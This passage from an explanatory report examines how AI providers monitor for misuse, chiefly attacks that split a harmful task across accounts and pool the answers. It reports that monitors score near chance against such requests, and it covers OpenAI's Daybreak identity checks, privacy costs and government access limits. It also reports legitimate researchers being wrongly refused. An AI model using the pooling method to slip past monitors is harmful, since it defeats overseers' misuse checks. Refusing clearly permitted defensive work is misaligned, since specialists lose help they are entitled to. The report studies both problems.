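| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison of accounts, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary, adapted from Chen and colleagues | 97.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Exact knowledge of what each request supplies | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |
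| Exact knowledge of who shares answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers added the last row as an ideal for comparison, and it is not one of the ten policies. It has information about who will combine the answers, so it can block only the request that would complete an attack. The policy in the row above has exact information about which function each request supplies, but not about who will use the answers together, so it has to block more than a fifth of the honest requests.

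The practical monitors had the same problem. Five of the eight scoring methods were very good at telling requests for the 365 functions from unrelated traffic, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. When they had to tell the attacker's requests from honest requests for the same functions, all eight scored between 0.49 and 0.54, which is close to chance. (The researchers had first removed a phrase that appeared only in the honest requests.)

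The test's design makes this failure almost inevitable, because the researchers rotated which of several equivalent requests belonged to the attacker so that the wording could not reveal which one did. The experiment therefore confirms the argument for traffic of this kind but doesn't show how much real traffic resembles it, as the researchers acknowledge. They also had to adapt the other monitors, some of which normally read a model's answers as well as the requests.

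The conclusion also depends on the 1 percent limit. If only 1 in 1,000 honest requests concerned a sensitive function, a policy that blocked 22.3 percent of those and nothing else would block about 0.02 percent of all honest requests, less than half the share that Anthropic's classifier refuses. A provider that could build such an accurate monitor might accept that rate, but nearly all the wrong refusals would fall on the few specialists who need those functions for their work.

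### Verified identity and restricted access

A provider can also use evidence from outside its request records. If it verified its users' identities, it could link one person's accounts and judge all of that person's requests together. In April 2025, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's identity check for customers who build on its models verified organisations, not individual users.

OpenAI's current programme for cybersecurity work, Daybreak, is much stricter. Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid account and a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to meet the account requirements, according to its help page.

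Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme get models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* (August 2026) reported that the programme had two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue members get fewer refusals from some models, but only Red members get fewer refusals from Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

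Restricted access helps if the standard models refuse at least one part of a harmful task. If every part looks ordinary, anyone can still ask a standard model for all of them. Verifying identity doesn't prevent pooling either, because three verified people can still share their answers. A check at one company also doesn't link a person to their accounts at another. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the programme's application form, that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

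Controlling how people use the answers would address pooling more directly. For example, a provider could run a sensitive program on its own computers and give the customer only the result. The August paper mentions restricted tools and sandboxes (closed environments for running software) among the possible measures.

OpenAI has a more limited control for its GPT-6 Cyber model, accepting organisations' API requests only from approved network addresses. Daybreak members must also keep to systems they own or have permission to test, but this condition relies largely on trust.

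### What the checks cost

All of these measures require people to give up some privacy. Monitors compare stored requests, and individual Daybreak members hand over identity documents. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a "surveillance mechanism" and warn against relying on their own results to control real traffic. OpenAI offers some customers Zero Data Retention, but projects that use it must set up additional safety processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

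Such a monitor could need a lot of storage. One of TwinGate's processors held 6 million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at the test's rate of 1,000 requests a second. Storing a week of traffic at that rate would take about 100 such processors. Sun and colleagues object to keeping requests indefinitely, partly for privacy reasons. They found that the system worked nearly as well with a quarter of the storage if it merged similar requests.

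The August paper also suggests privacy-preserving credentials, which could let people prove they have passed an identity check without giving the AI company their names. The company would still have to link each person's requests together, and a long enough series of questions can reveal who someone is.

Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI's support staff can neither overturn a failed verification nor explain the checks behind it. A fault in the verification process once led the company to remove some individual members' access. OpenAI apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

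Governments can impose much broader restrictions. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, doesn't give the company's reason, but a provider that cannot check its users' nationality has few other ways to comply. The same month, OpenAI limited its own new model to partners the administration had approved, and described the arrangement as temporary. The Stanford security expert Alex Stamos told O'Brien that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic.

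Approved researchers are still sometimes wrongly refused. OpenAI warns Daybreak members that its systems may block a request that looks offensive or is too ambiguous, and that the model may also decline. A security researcher who has submitted a government ID and bought a hardware key can therefore still have a clearly defensive request refused. In that case, the help page suggests contacting Support.
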